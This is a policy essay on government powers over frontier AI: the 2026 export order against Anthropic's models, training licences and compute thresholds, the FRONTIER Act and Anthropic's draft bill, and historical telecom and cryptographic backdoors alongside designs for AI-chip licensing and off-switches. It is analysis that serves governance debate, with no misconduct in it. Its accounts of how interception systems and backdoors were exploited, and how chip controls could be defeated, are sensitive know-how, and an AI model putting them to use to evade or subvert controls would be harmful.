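Written reasons would probably have made the most difference. Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, so its engineers had to work out which report had caused the order. With the report and a stated standard for fixing the problem, they could have started on a new filter at once. Commerce would also have had to justify the order's scope. A way around Fable 5's filters does not explain a ban on Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and went only to trusted organisations. Chinese access to Mythos might explain it, but Commerce would have had to say so in writing. The ban was based on nationality because export law covers foreigners;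 the jailbreak does not explain that choice, since an American criminal could use it just as easily.

Six days after the order, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Commerce for much of this information. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked what evidence the department had, whether other public models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted. A developer should not need members of Congress to ask those questions for it. If publishing the full answers would have taught people how to carry out the jailbreak, Commerce could have given the answers to Anthropic and the judge in confidence and published a summary.

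The seven-day limit would have forced Commerce to decide again on 19 June and 26 June. By 19 June, it would have had a week to test Anthropic's claim that other models could do the same things. Officials might still have renewed the order out of caution, and governments often renew emergency measures routinely. Each renewal should therefore require new evidence or a fresh assessment of the old evidence. A 60-day limit, which might suit letters about chip sales, would have made no difference because Commerce lifted the order after 18 days.

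A judge would have made Commerce explain why using a model counts as an export. That might have ended or at least narrowed the order, but judges tend to defer to the government on security. In April the appeals court refused to pause the supply chain designation while it considered the case. It contrasted "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the risks of interfering in military procurement during a conflict, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

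That case also shows why the deadline matters. One of the laws behind the designation gave Anthropic 60 days to ask the appeals court for review, a right that export law does not offer. Anthropic filed its petition on 9 March (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*), and even on an expedited schedule the court did not decide it until 25 September. At that pace, an order against a model could last most of the model's commercial life before a court ruled on it. Customers should also be able to seek review, since a developer negotiating with the government may prefer not to sue.

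If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as Sacks believed, these rules would not have delayed the shut-off. The main risk is that a judge who misunderstood the evidence might have restored a dangerous model a week later, which is a reason to give the court independent technical advisers.

Officials could also easily avoid the rules by asking a company to withdraw a model voluntarily, which would leave no order for a judge to review. They first asked Anthropic to do this with Fable 5, and another company might have agreed. Congress could require officials to record any such request and send it to the relevant committees within days. The company could still agree, but Congress would know about the request.

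## Licences to train large AI models

The June order took two models away from people who were already using them. Under a training licence, a developer would need the government's permission before it trained a model. Neither the United States nor the European Union requires such a licence, though people on both sides of the debate often use the word "licence" for much weaker rules.

### Reporting, permission and the power to stop

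Under a reporting duty, a developer must tell the government about a large training run but can continue while officials read the report. Under a permission rule, the developer must wait for approval, so officials can delay a project by doing nothing. Under a power to stop, the developer can start without approval, and officials must act to halt the training or withdraw the finished model.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10^26 FLOP and share the results of their safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The requirement ended with the order in January 2025.

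The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and gives its developer two weeks to notify the European Commission. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that this presumption is rebuttable, so a developer can argue that its model is less capable than its size suggests. The Commission can also make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a one-page framework that would have required companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, to get a licence from an independent body. It never became law. Two years later, the same senators introduced a bill that would make the most powerful developers submit their models for government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier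 AI*. Compulsory testing can work much like a licence if officials can postpone the test. In February 2026, AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* listed the bill as not enacted.

China has the closest rule in force to a licensing requirement, though it applies to public services rather than to training. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, which in practice decides whether they can launch. The assessment covers political content as well as safety, so the government can use it to keep out models that criticise the government.

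The main AI bill before the US Congress is the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which combines reporting duties with a power to stop. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with a much weaker power to stop. The table compares these texts as of early December 2026.

| Text | What the developer must do | Who can stop a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | Report training runs above 10^26 FLOP | Nobody under this order | Revoked January 2025 |
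| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission above 10^25 FLOP and manage risks | The Commission | In force |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | Get a licence | The licensing body | Never enacted |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Nothing; early government review is voluntary | Nobody under this order | In force |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Publish safety information and report incidents above 10^26 FLOP | The Secretary of Commerce | Before Congress |
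| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Undergo outside evaluation | A federal court, at Commerce's request | Company proposal |

Other US proposals contain only one part of a licensing system. A House bill of June 2026 would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Another bill would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

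None of the US bills is close to passing. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and leading AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). It will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

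### Who a threshold catches

A developer with 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of an H100, could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. This assumes the chips run at 40% of that speed, or 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second in total, because they spend much of their time waiting for data. The developer would pass the EU's threshold in less than three days. With 10,000 such chips, reaching 10^26 FLOP would take more than nine months.

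The 29-day run uses about 69 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $140 million, so a threshold of 10^26 doesn't affect universities or ordinary start-ups, but it does affect new companies with enough money to challenge the leaders, which are the companies an incumbent would most like to slow down.

Training compute is only a rough measure of how dangerous a model is. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* treats R1 as evidence that restricting chips does not prevent highly capable models. DeepSeek's published figures imply that it trained the underlying model with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below both the American and the European thresholds. Removing the safeguards from an existing model takes far less compute than that.

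### Who can move the threshold

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that pace continued, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10^24 three years later. A threshold meant to cover models of a given capability therefore has to fall over time. But chips are also getting cheaper, so more companies cross a fixed threshold each year, and a threshold meant to cover only the leading developers has to rise.

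An official who sets the computing threshold above which a company needs a licence can use it to favour particular companies. If a new competitor planned a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the official could lower the threshold to 3 × 10^25 just before the run started, when established companies had already trained their models. The official could also raise the threshold to exempt a favoured company.

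Under the 2023 executive order, Commerce could change the technical conditions in either direction. The European Commission can also amend its threshold, though the European Parliament or the member states can object. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce raise its threshold but not lower it. Any increase would require public comment and take effect at least 180 days after publication. Allowing only increases would stop officials from gradually extending their reach to smaller developers, but it would also stop them from lowering the threshold as training methods improve. The bill nevertheless tells them to take improved algorithms into account, which will often be a reason to lower the threshold.

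A better rule would also let the regulator lower the threshold, but only with published evidence about what smaller models can do. The lower threshold would apply only to training runs that start after a notice period. Congress could require its own approval for large reductions.

### The licensing debate of 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known case for considering licences. It argues that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to make a released model reliably safe, and that models spread quickly once somebody steals or publishes them. It proposes safety standards, registration of advanced models and enforcement of the standards, possibly through licences.

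An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in the magazine Asterisk, suggested that developers register each large training run in advance. They would describe the planned model, its predecessor's safety test results and the tests the new model would face. One possible standard was a cap on how much larger each model could be than the last one verified as safe.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, replied to Anderljung and colleagues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that developers cannot guarantee that a general-purpose model will be safe, any more than a computer maker can guarantee what buyers will do with its machines. He also argued that under licensing, companies with a licence would have the full model while everyone else got a restricted product. If AI became as powerful as the supporters of licensing feared, he warned,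 that gap would give a few companies and governments enormous power over everyone else. He preferred to regulate how people use AI.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more practical objection in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). As training gets cheaper, more people can do it without permission. Licensing would also leave many products depending on a few companies' models, so a single flaw could affect all of them.

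Their first point is right about any fixed level of capability, as DeepSeek's model suggests. It is weaker for the most advanced models, which still need enormous clusters. Even if licensing delayed the spread of a dangerous capability by only a year or two, software companies could use that time to fix the flaws the capability would expose.

The argument about power is harder to answer, and how serious it is depends on three things:

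- **Fixed costs.** A safety team that costs $5 million a year is a small expense beside a $140 million training run. Waiting is much more expensive. If a start-up had to keep 100,000 rented chips idle for 90 days while officials considered its application, the rent would come to about $430 million at $2 an hour. A large company could use the chips for something else in the meantime.
- **Influence over standards.** Several of Anderljung's co-authors worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Regulators need such people's expertise, but a company can recommend tests that suit its own methods. Incumbents don't always want strict rules, though. Anthropic's draft drew criticism because it was too weak.
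- **Open models.** A developer that publishes a model's weights can't monitor users or withdraw the model later. A licence that required either would ban open models without saying so. Yet a mistake with an open model is also the hardest to correct, so the safety case for checking it before release is unusually strong.

A regulator could reduce the harm to open developers by allowing them to publish any model whose dangerous capabilities are already available elsewhere. They would be some months behind the leaders but still free to compete with them. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier model counts the compute used to train the original model as well as any later changes, so even a small company that only slightly modified a very large open model might be subject to the bill.

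### What the FRONTIER Act would let Commerce do

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would not require a licence to train or release a model. Developers that use more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model would have to publish information about each new model's capabilities and risks, and report serious incidents such as theft of the weights. A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an outside verifier licensed by the Commerce Department.

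This arrangement spares smaller challengers most of the cost, but it gives Commerce some indirect power over the largest developers. The verifier has to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, a standard that leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Commerce would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved fell short of that standard, unless the verifier had warned the developer and recommended adequate fixes. A verifier that relies on its licence for all its income may hesitate to approve a model that officials dislike.

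The power to stop work on a model is much more direct, because the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". In outline, that means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident would have to involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) gives a maximum civil penalty of $10 million per violation per day for defying an order.

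The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, without warning if the danger left no time for it. The order would lapse after 45 days at most. It would have to describe the risk, the conditions for ending the order and, where possible, how the developer could fix the problem. Anthropic would have benefited from all these limits in June. The developer could also demand a hearing, where Commerce would have to show adequate evidence, although the Secretary could choose the hearing officer.

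Courts could not review a provisional order until Commerce replaced it with a final one, except to hear certain constitutional claims. The exception seems to cover only challenges to the law itself, so a developer that accused officials of punishing it for its speech might have to wait. The June order lasted 18 days and would have ended before any ordinary review. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it indefinitely by making a new finding each time.

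The bill would also ban every federal official, including the president, from using another law to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent a repeat of June's use of export law, but only if officials cited that risk. An administration could avoid the ban by citing concerns about Chinese access instead.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Anthropic confirmed the draft and called its contents "sensible policies" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Its harm thresholds are almost the same as those in the FRONTIER Act. The main difference is that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model, and no other agency or official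 could suspend one (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

Under the draft bill described in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), a court would decide whether to block a model "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the outside evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

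Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but could certify themselves, and the department could not set standards for them later. Developers could pay evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering cheap and undemanding audits. The draft would also override some state AI laws and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risk. Florida was already trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards, and the draft might have blocked that effort. After criticism, Anthropic said the draft's wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

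Hashim sees Anthropic's draft as the work of a company targeted by a "capricious executive branch". Anthropic has good reason to want a judge involved, and its draft would also protect smaller developers from an abusive official. But it would make dangerous models too hard to stop. A judge can rule on an urgent request within hours, but officials often need days to gather convincing evidence, and a model can do a lot of damage in that time. Evaluators chosen and paid by the developer would give the judge little independent evidence.

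### A treaty that would cap training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, wants to halt progress towards AI that far surpasses humans. Its 2025 paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training used. Developers would have to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and accept monitoring. They could use no more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.

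The proposed treaty would require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips to be in a monitored facility. At 40% of their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the threshold for monitoring a training run, and about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the threshold for banning it. A small hidden cluster therefore couldn't train a banned model in a reasonable time. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could reach the ban threshold in seven hours, so the treaty depends on knowing where the chips are.

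If MIRI is right about the danger, a limit on everyone is safer than a licence, because no company or government gets to continue alone. But someone still has to decide the exceptions. An international technical body could grant them for fields it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, and could allow some training runs above the limit under its supervision. Governments would compete for influence over that body. A country whose medical project won an exception might learn techniques useful for much more than medicine.

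The cap could also preserve the lead of companies that trained large models before it took effect. They could keep selling those models, while a newcomer could not legally train one as capable. The treaty's members could reduce this advantage by making the companies offer access on equal terms, or by applying similar limits to the use of older models. Exceptions to the cap should need the agreement of several governments with different interests, which should publish their reasons unless doing so would reveal dangerous methods.

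### Rules that give officials less power

US merger law offers a middle course between requiring a licence and requiring a court order. Companies planning a large merger have to notify the government and usually wait 30 days, which officials can extend by demanding more documents. The companies can then go ahead unless the government gets a judge to stop them. A similar rule for AI would give officials time to examine a training run without letting them block it by not responding. They could halt a run immediately if they found an urgent danger, but would then have to persuade a judge within days that the halt was justified. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would instead have to sue, and in most cases could do so only after a final order.

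If a legislature requires developers to get a licence before training, it should set a deadline after which silence counts as approval. American drug companies can begin a clinical trial 30 days after they apply unless the regulator objects. An overloaded AI regulator might let a dangerous training run through this way, so it would still need the power to stop the run later. Officials could also object to every application on the last day. Requiring a specific reason for each objection and letting developers appeal would make that harder.

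Officials should judge applications against published tests, such as whether a model gives useful help to someone building a biological weapon, rather than against a general idea of the public interest. Tests will miss some dangers, so officials need some discretion. Whenever they depart from the tests, they should have to explain why in writing and treat other developers' models the same way.

The rules should also bind the government's own projects. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government", and the EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act can apply to some people and uses but not others, so a Secretary could keep a powerful model from the public and every foreign ally while the Pentagon went on using it. Sometimes that would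 be justified, for example if the military needed the model to repair its own software. But government projects should have to meet the same safety standards, and inspectors with security clearance should report on them to Congress.

Putting expiry dates on the government's powers helps, because officials must justify an emergency order again to renew it, and legislators must reconsider whether they still need a law. A developer's permission should not expire during a training run, because officials could then make new demands at each renewal.

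## Government access built into communications equipment

An override built into a device works for anyone who gets the key or breaks into the system that operates it, whereas a law that lets officials stop a training run is of no use to a foreign spy. No government has yet required such an override in AI chips, but governments have arranged similar access to telephones for decades, and other people have sometimes ended up using it.

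### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones designed by the National Security Agency (NSA). It would protect calls from ordinary eavesdroppers but leave the police a way to listen. Matt Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* explains that at the start of each call, the chip sent a copy of that call's key, encrypted with another key known to the government. An agent with a wiretap could decrypt the copy and then the call, however strong the encryption was.

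Each chip had its own key for this purpose, and no single agency held it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) stored one 80-bit number for each chip, the Treasury Department stored another, and both were needed to produce the key. Someone with only one number learned nothing about the key, because all 2^80 possibilities (about 10^24) remained equally likely. Giving each agency half of an 80-bit key would have been much less secure, because either half would have left only about 10^12 possibilities to try.

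The split was meant to stop a thief, a corrupt employee or one overreaching agency, acting alone, from decrypting calls. It gave less protection against the government as a whole, because both agencies answered to the president. The protection also ended once the agencies released a key. Investigators could then decrypt every call from that phone, including calls outside the dates of the warrant, and the public had to trust them to destroy the key.

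In 1994 Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, reported a flaw that let two people use the chip's encryption while preventing the government from listening in. The New York Times (1994) reported that the flaw would not have helped anyone else listen in. NIST (1994) replied that the design still gave users secure communications while allowing lawful wiretaps, and that private companies were free not to use it. The reply was a fair defence of the chip's security for its users, but it did not support the case for police access, because criminals with technical help could have avoided the wiretaps while the government would still have held everyone else's keys.

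Few customers wanted the chip. The NSA kept the chip's encryption method secret, so most outside experts could not check it, and buyers could already get encryption to which the government held no keys. Foreign customers had even less reason to buy a phone whose calls US agencies could decrypt. Industry executives also worried that a federal standard would be the first step towards making the chip compulsory, according to The New York Times. The Justice Department was the only significant buyer of phones with the chip, and the project had ended by 1996.

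### The Athens wiretaps

Clipper was never used widely enough to show whether outsiders would try to steal its keys, but intruders have exploited phone companies' wiretap systems. Most phone networks have a lawful interception function, which copies a suspect's calls to the police once a court has approved the tap. Between August 2004 and March 2005, intruders used this function to tap about 100 phones on Vodafone's Greek network.

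In *The Athens Affair*, Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstructed the case from testimony to the Greek parliament. The targets included the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens and senior military officers. The intruders also tapped journalists, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy.

Vodafone had not bought the wiretapping option, but a software upgrade in 2003 installed part of it anyway, without the management program that normally tracked authorised taps. Greece's decree on how to carry out lawful interception took effect only on 10 March 2005, two days after Vodafone ordered its technicians to remove the intruders' software. AI chips could likewise contain a capability that their owners had not ordered and were not monitoring, if a manufacturer put a shut-off in every chip but activated it only for certain countries.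 Buyers elsewhere would have a dormant shut-off that an intruder might activate, and probably none of the safeguards that came with the active version.

Engineers discovered the taps because some text messages had failed to arrive. Vodafone immediately removed the software, which probably warned the intruders, and later lost access logs and visitor records through routine upgrades and disposal. *The Athens Affair*, published in July 2007 after Greece's communications privacy authority had fined Vodafone €76 million, still could not identify who was responsible. In 2015 Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for an American they linked to the US embassy, but apparently no court has convicted anyone. *The Greek Cellphone Tapping Scandal* (2007), a commentary on the article, concludes that everyone who designs or operates a system, not just the security staff, should pay attention to its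 logs.

### Salt Typhoon and the FBI's own network

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the US government links to China. In a joint statement on 13 November 2024, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2024) confirmed that Chinese-linked hackers had broken into several telecommunications companies. The hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied some information that law enforcement had requested under court orders.

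The statement did not say that the hackers had operated any wiretaps. The Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025) cites press reports suggesting that they might have targeted the systems carriers use for court-approved surveillance. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, explains that a 1994 law, CALEA, requires American carriers to assist with authorised wiretaps. EPIC also says the hackers succeeded by exploiting the system that carriers had to build under this law, which goes further than officials have confirmed. Salt Typhoon is therefore good evidence that spies can steal the information surrounding a wiretap, but much weaker evidence than Athens that they can take over the wiretap itself.

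The hackers breached at least nine US carriers, including Verizon and AT&T, and targeted the phone of then presidential candidate Donald Trump, according to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026). The FBI had spent years seeking access to encrypted messages, but it responded to the breaches by recommending that Americans use end-to-end encrypted messaging.

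A report that CISA commissioned had warned in June 2022 of "major structural vulnerabilities" in US phone networks, but CISA kept it from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden says publishing it would have given Congress time to require better security and prevent the hacks. He may be overstating this, because former officials told Gallagher that the hackers did not get in through a weakness the report identified. Even so, an agency responsible for a control has a reason to hide the control's faults from critics as well as from attackers, so someone independent should also be able to report them to the legislature.

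In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that CALEA also requires carriers to secure their networks, but it reversed that ruling in November 2025.

Intruders have also breached the FBI's own network for managing wiretaps. The Justice Department classified the breach as a "major incident" in March 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). The network held surveillance data and personal details of people under investigation. The department's notice to Congress did not say who was responsible or exactly what they might have taken. A thief who copied such records could learn whom the FBI was watching. A breach of a government's chip-tracking system could reveal similar information, such as which companies officials suspect of smuggling.

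### One real backdoor and one imagined one

A control can do harm even if nobody misuses it, because customers who can't check how it works may assume the worst, sometimes correctly. Dual_EC_DRBG was a method of generating the random numbers used to create encryption keys. NIST made it a standard in 2006, with two constants that came from the NSA. The following year, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret that would let them predict the output.

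In September 2013, newspapers reported that the NSA had put a backdoor in the generator (Bernstein and Lange, 2016, *Failures in NIST's ECC standards*). The reports described a $250 million-a-year programme whose aims included making commercial encryption easier for the NSA to exploit. That month, NIST advised people to stop using the generator.

The design may also have helped somebody other than the NSA. In December 2015 Juniper Networks disclosed that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Some of the firewalls used Dual_EC_DRBG, and outside researchers found that someone had replaced one of its constants. Whoever chose the new constant could probably have decrypted Juniper customers' traffic.

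The 2013 reports led people to ask what else the NSA had tampered with. People had long wondered about a set of elliptic curves that NIST adopted in 2000. Elliptic curves are mathematical objects used in much of the internet's encryption. Each curve in the set came from a seed, an arbitrary number that a standard procedure scrambled to produce part of the curve's equation. The scrambling stops a designer from choosing a curve directly, but the designer can still try seeds until one produces a curve with a secret weakness.

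The NSA supplied the seeds without explanation. The best available account was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee who died in 2023, had made them from a joke such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but nobody could find the exact words.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) showed that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock in 1997 and 1998. Filippo Valsorda reproduced the result in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) and calculated that it left the NSA little room to cheat. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, or roughly 2^26 possible starting times. Even if the NSA could have used any of them and picked from the first 16 suitable curves each time, it would have had only about 2^30 (a billion) options. A technique that two cryptographers had described for planting a weak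 curve relied on about 2^70 options, a trillion times as many.

Most specialists had always trusted the curves. But Valsorda thinks the speculation harmed confidence in sound encryption, which is partly why he had offered a reward for the answer. Robinson (2026) writes in *A Good Day for Cryptography* that such doubt "chips away at trust". Yet the public could not easily tell the harmless seeds from the dangerous constants. Both came from the NSA through NIST, and Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that the agency's record gave people a reason to be suspicious.

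Competitors can also exploit suspicion of backdoors. *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2015) reports that in the early 1990s, supporters of RSA, a patented encryption method, claimed the NSA had put a backdoor in a rival government standard for digital signatures. AI chips have already attracted similar accusations. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no evidence. Nvidia would have found the accusation much harder to answer if the chips had contained a real control whose workings were secret.

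### Explaining every choice

The NSA could have prevented most of the doubt about its curves by writing down how it generated the seeds and publishing the program. Designers can also use numbers that leave them less choice, as a German-led group did in 2005 when it derived the seeds for its curves from the digits of π and e.

Even that leaves some room for cheating, according to *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015). A designer still has to choose which constant to start from, how to write it down and which scrambling procedure to apply. Twenty choices with two reasonable options each would give about a million possible curves. The designer could search these for a weak one and publish it with a sensible explanation. It is therefore safer to publish the whole procedure before running it and to record the rejected results. Valsorda found no good explanation for why about half of the valid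 seeds that the NSA's method produced never appeared in the standard. The gap is too small to hide a backdoor, but a record of the rejected results would have explained it.

The designer of a chip control could publish every command the chip accepts, what information it sends, and how officials chose any limits, such as the longest delay that still passes a location check. The designer could also publish the method of generating and storing the keys, though the keys themselves have to stay secret. Outsiders would also need to check that the chips on sale match the published design. Engineers have proposed that AI chips use open designs and keys shared among several parties.

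Disclosing an interception capability does more to prevent false suspicion than to stop intruders from using it. Ericsson, which made Vodafone's equipment, had told Vodafone that the new software included such a capability, and the intruders still used it. Manufacturers should therefore leave the capability out of any equipment whose owner is not legally required to provide it.

### How AI chips differ from telephones

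The systems in these cases exposed private messages, whereas a chip control might reveal where computers are or stop them from working. An owner can restart chips after a wrongful shutdown, though by then the owner may be far behind a competitor, while a recorded conversation can't be taken back. A shutdown is also hard to hide, because a company would know almost immediately that 10,000 of its chips had stopped, whereas the Athens taps lasted about seven months. Secretly copying a chip registry would be more like the Athens wiretapping, because the chips' owners might never find out.

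Most phone users have no way to inspect the network. AI chips are far fewer than the billions of phones in use, and the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute can afford engineers to examine their chips and lawyers to challenge what the engineers find. This should make secret abuse harder than it was in a phone network. But stealing the shut-off keys for one popular type of chip could do more damage, because those keys might be enough to stop a large share of the world's AI services at once.

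Clipper failed partly because customers had alternatives. An AI developer that dislikes a control in Nvidia's chips has few other suppliers, so buyers are less likely to reject a bad design. They may also have less reason to. Government access weakened the privacy that people bought encrypted phones for, whereas a location check would not slow down model training.

These cases are well known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often outsiders take over a built-in control. Police in many countries use lawful interception routinely, and in 2007 Prevelakis and Spinellis described major network break-ins as "exceedingly uncommon". But there have probably been more cases than the known ones, since the Athens taps might have continued for much longer if the text messages had arrived.

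## Chips that need a renewable licence to run

A chip with an operating licence would stop, or slow drastically, unless the issuer kept renewing the licence. The issuer could therefore shut down a data centre by not answering a renewal request, even if the owner had bought the chips years earlier and installed them in another country. No government requires such licences for AI chips, though Representative Bill Foster has promised a bill that would.

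The idea took its present form in 2024. In January the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips*, which compared operating licences to the product keys that unlock commercial software. CNAS wanted narrower export controls. If smugglers couldn't use a stolen chip, the United States could safely sell chips to more countries. A working paper from RAND, another American research organisation, described a similar scheme called offline licensing. Ansari reports that under this scheme a chip would fall to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expired. A cluster of 10,000 H100s that could reach 10^25 FLOP in a month would then take about eight years.

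### How the chip checks its licence

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out the simplest version in detail:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique ID that the owner can read but not change. It also puts the issuer's public key in the chip's firmware, the basic software that starts and controls the hardware. The issuer keeps the matching private key secret.
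2. The owner sends the chip's ID to the issuer. If the issuer approves, it signs a small file containing that ID, a serial number and an amount of use.
3. The chip checks that the signature is genuine, that the ID is its own and that the serial number is higher than the last one it accepted. The owner therefore can't forge a licence, copy one from another chip or use one twice.
4. The chip records the serial number in memory that the owner can't rewrite, adds the allowance to a meter and starts work.
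5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts until it finds another valid licence.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. At 1.7 billion cycles per second, the licence would last just under a week.

The chip needs no internet connection, because the owner can email the request from another computer and carry the licence to the chip by hand. The issuer doesn't have to find a smuggled chip or send it a signal. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) argues for making chips stop by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" message to a shielded chip in an unknown place.

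In the 2024 design, the licence issuer holds one private key and the chipmaker holds another, which it uses to sign firmware. The chipmaker could use its key to sign an update that replaces the issuer's public key with someone else's. A government with power over the chipmaker could therefore change who issues the licences after customers have bought the chips.

Petrie's 2025 design avoids this by wiring the issuer's public key permanently into the circuit. It also repeats the licence check in thousands of small blocks across the chip, so an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. Ansari thinks 40,000 is tight once engineers add protection against physical attacks. Because the key is permanent, nobody can replace an issuer that becomes corrupt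 or goes out of business. If every copy of the private key were lost, the chips would never run again.

### What today's chips can already do

Nvidia's H100 already won't start with firmware that Nvidia hasn't signed, or with an older version that Nvidia has withdrawn. Each chip also has its own secret key and can produce signed attestations. Petrie estimated in 2024 that engineers could use these features to build a prototype licence check in about three months, and that a firmware update could add the check to chips already in use within a year. Governments could make the update compulsory or a condition of buying more chips, so chips bought without a licence requirement could later be given one.

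Nobody has publicly done this, and the H100 lacks some important parts that a licence would need. One is a meter that the owner can't tamper with. The H100 counts its own operations, but users can reset such counters, which exist to help programmers find faults (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*). RAND found that the H100's protections don't defend the chip's own operation against physical attack.

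Little had changed by April 2026. Ansari rated hardware off-switches as plausible but said no working prototypes existed. He rated remote disablement as politically speculative, because countries that import chips would resist giving a foreign state the power to disable them.

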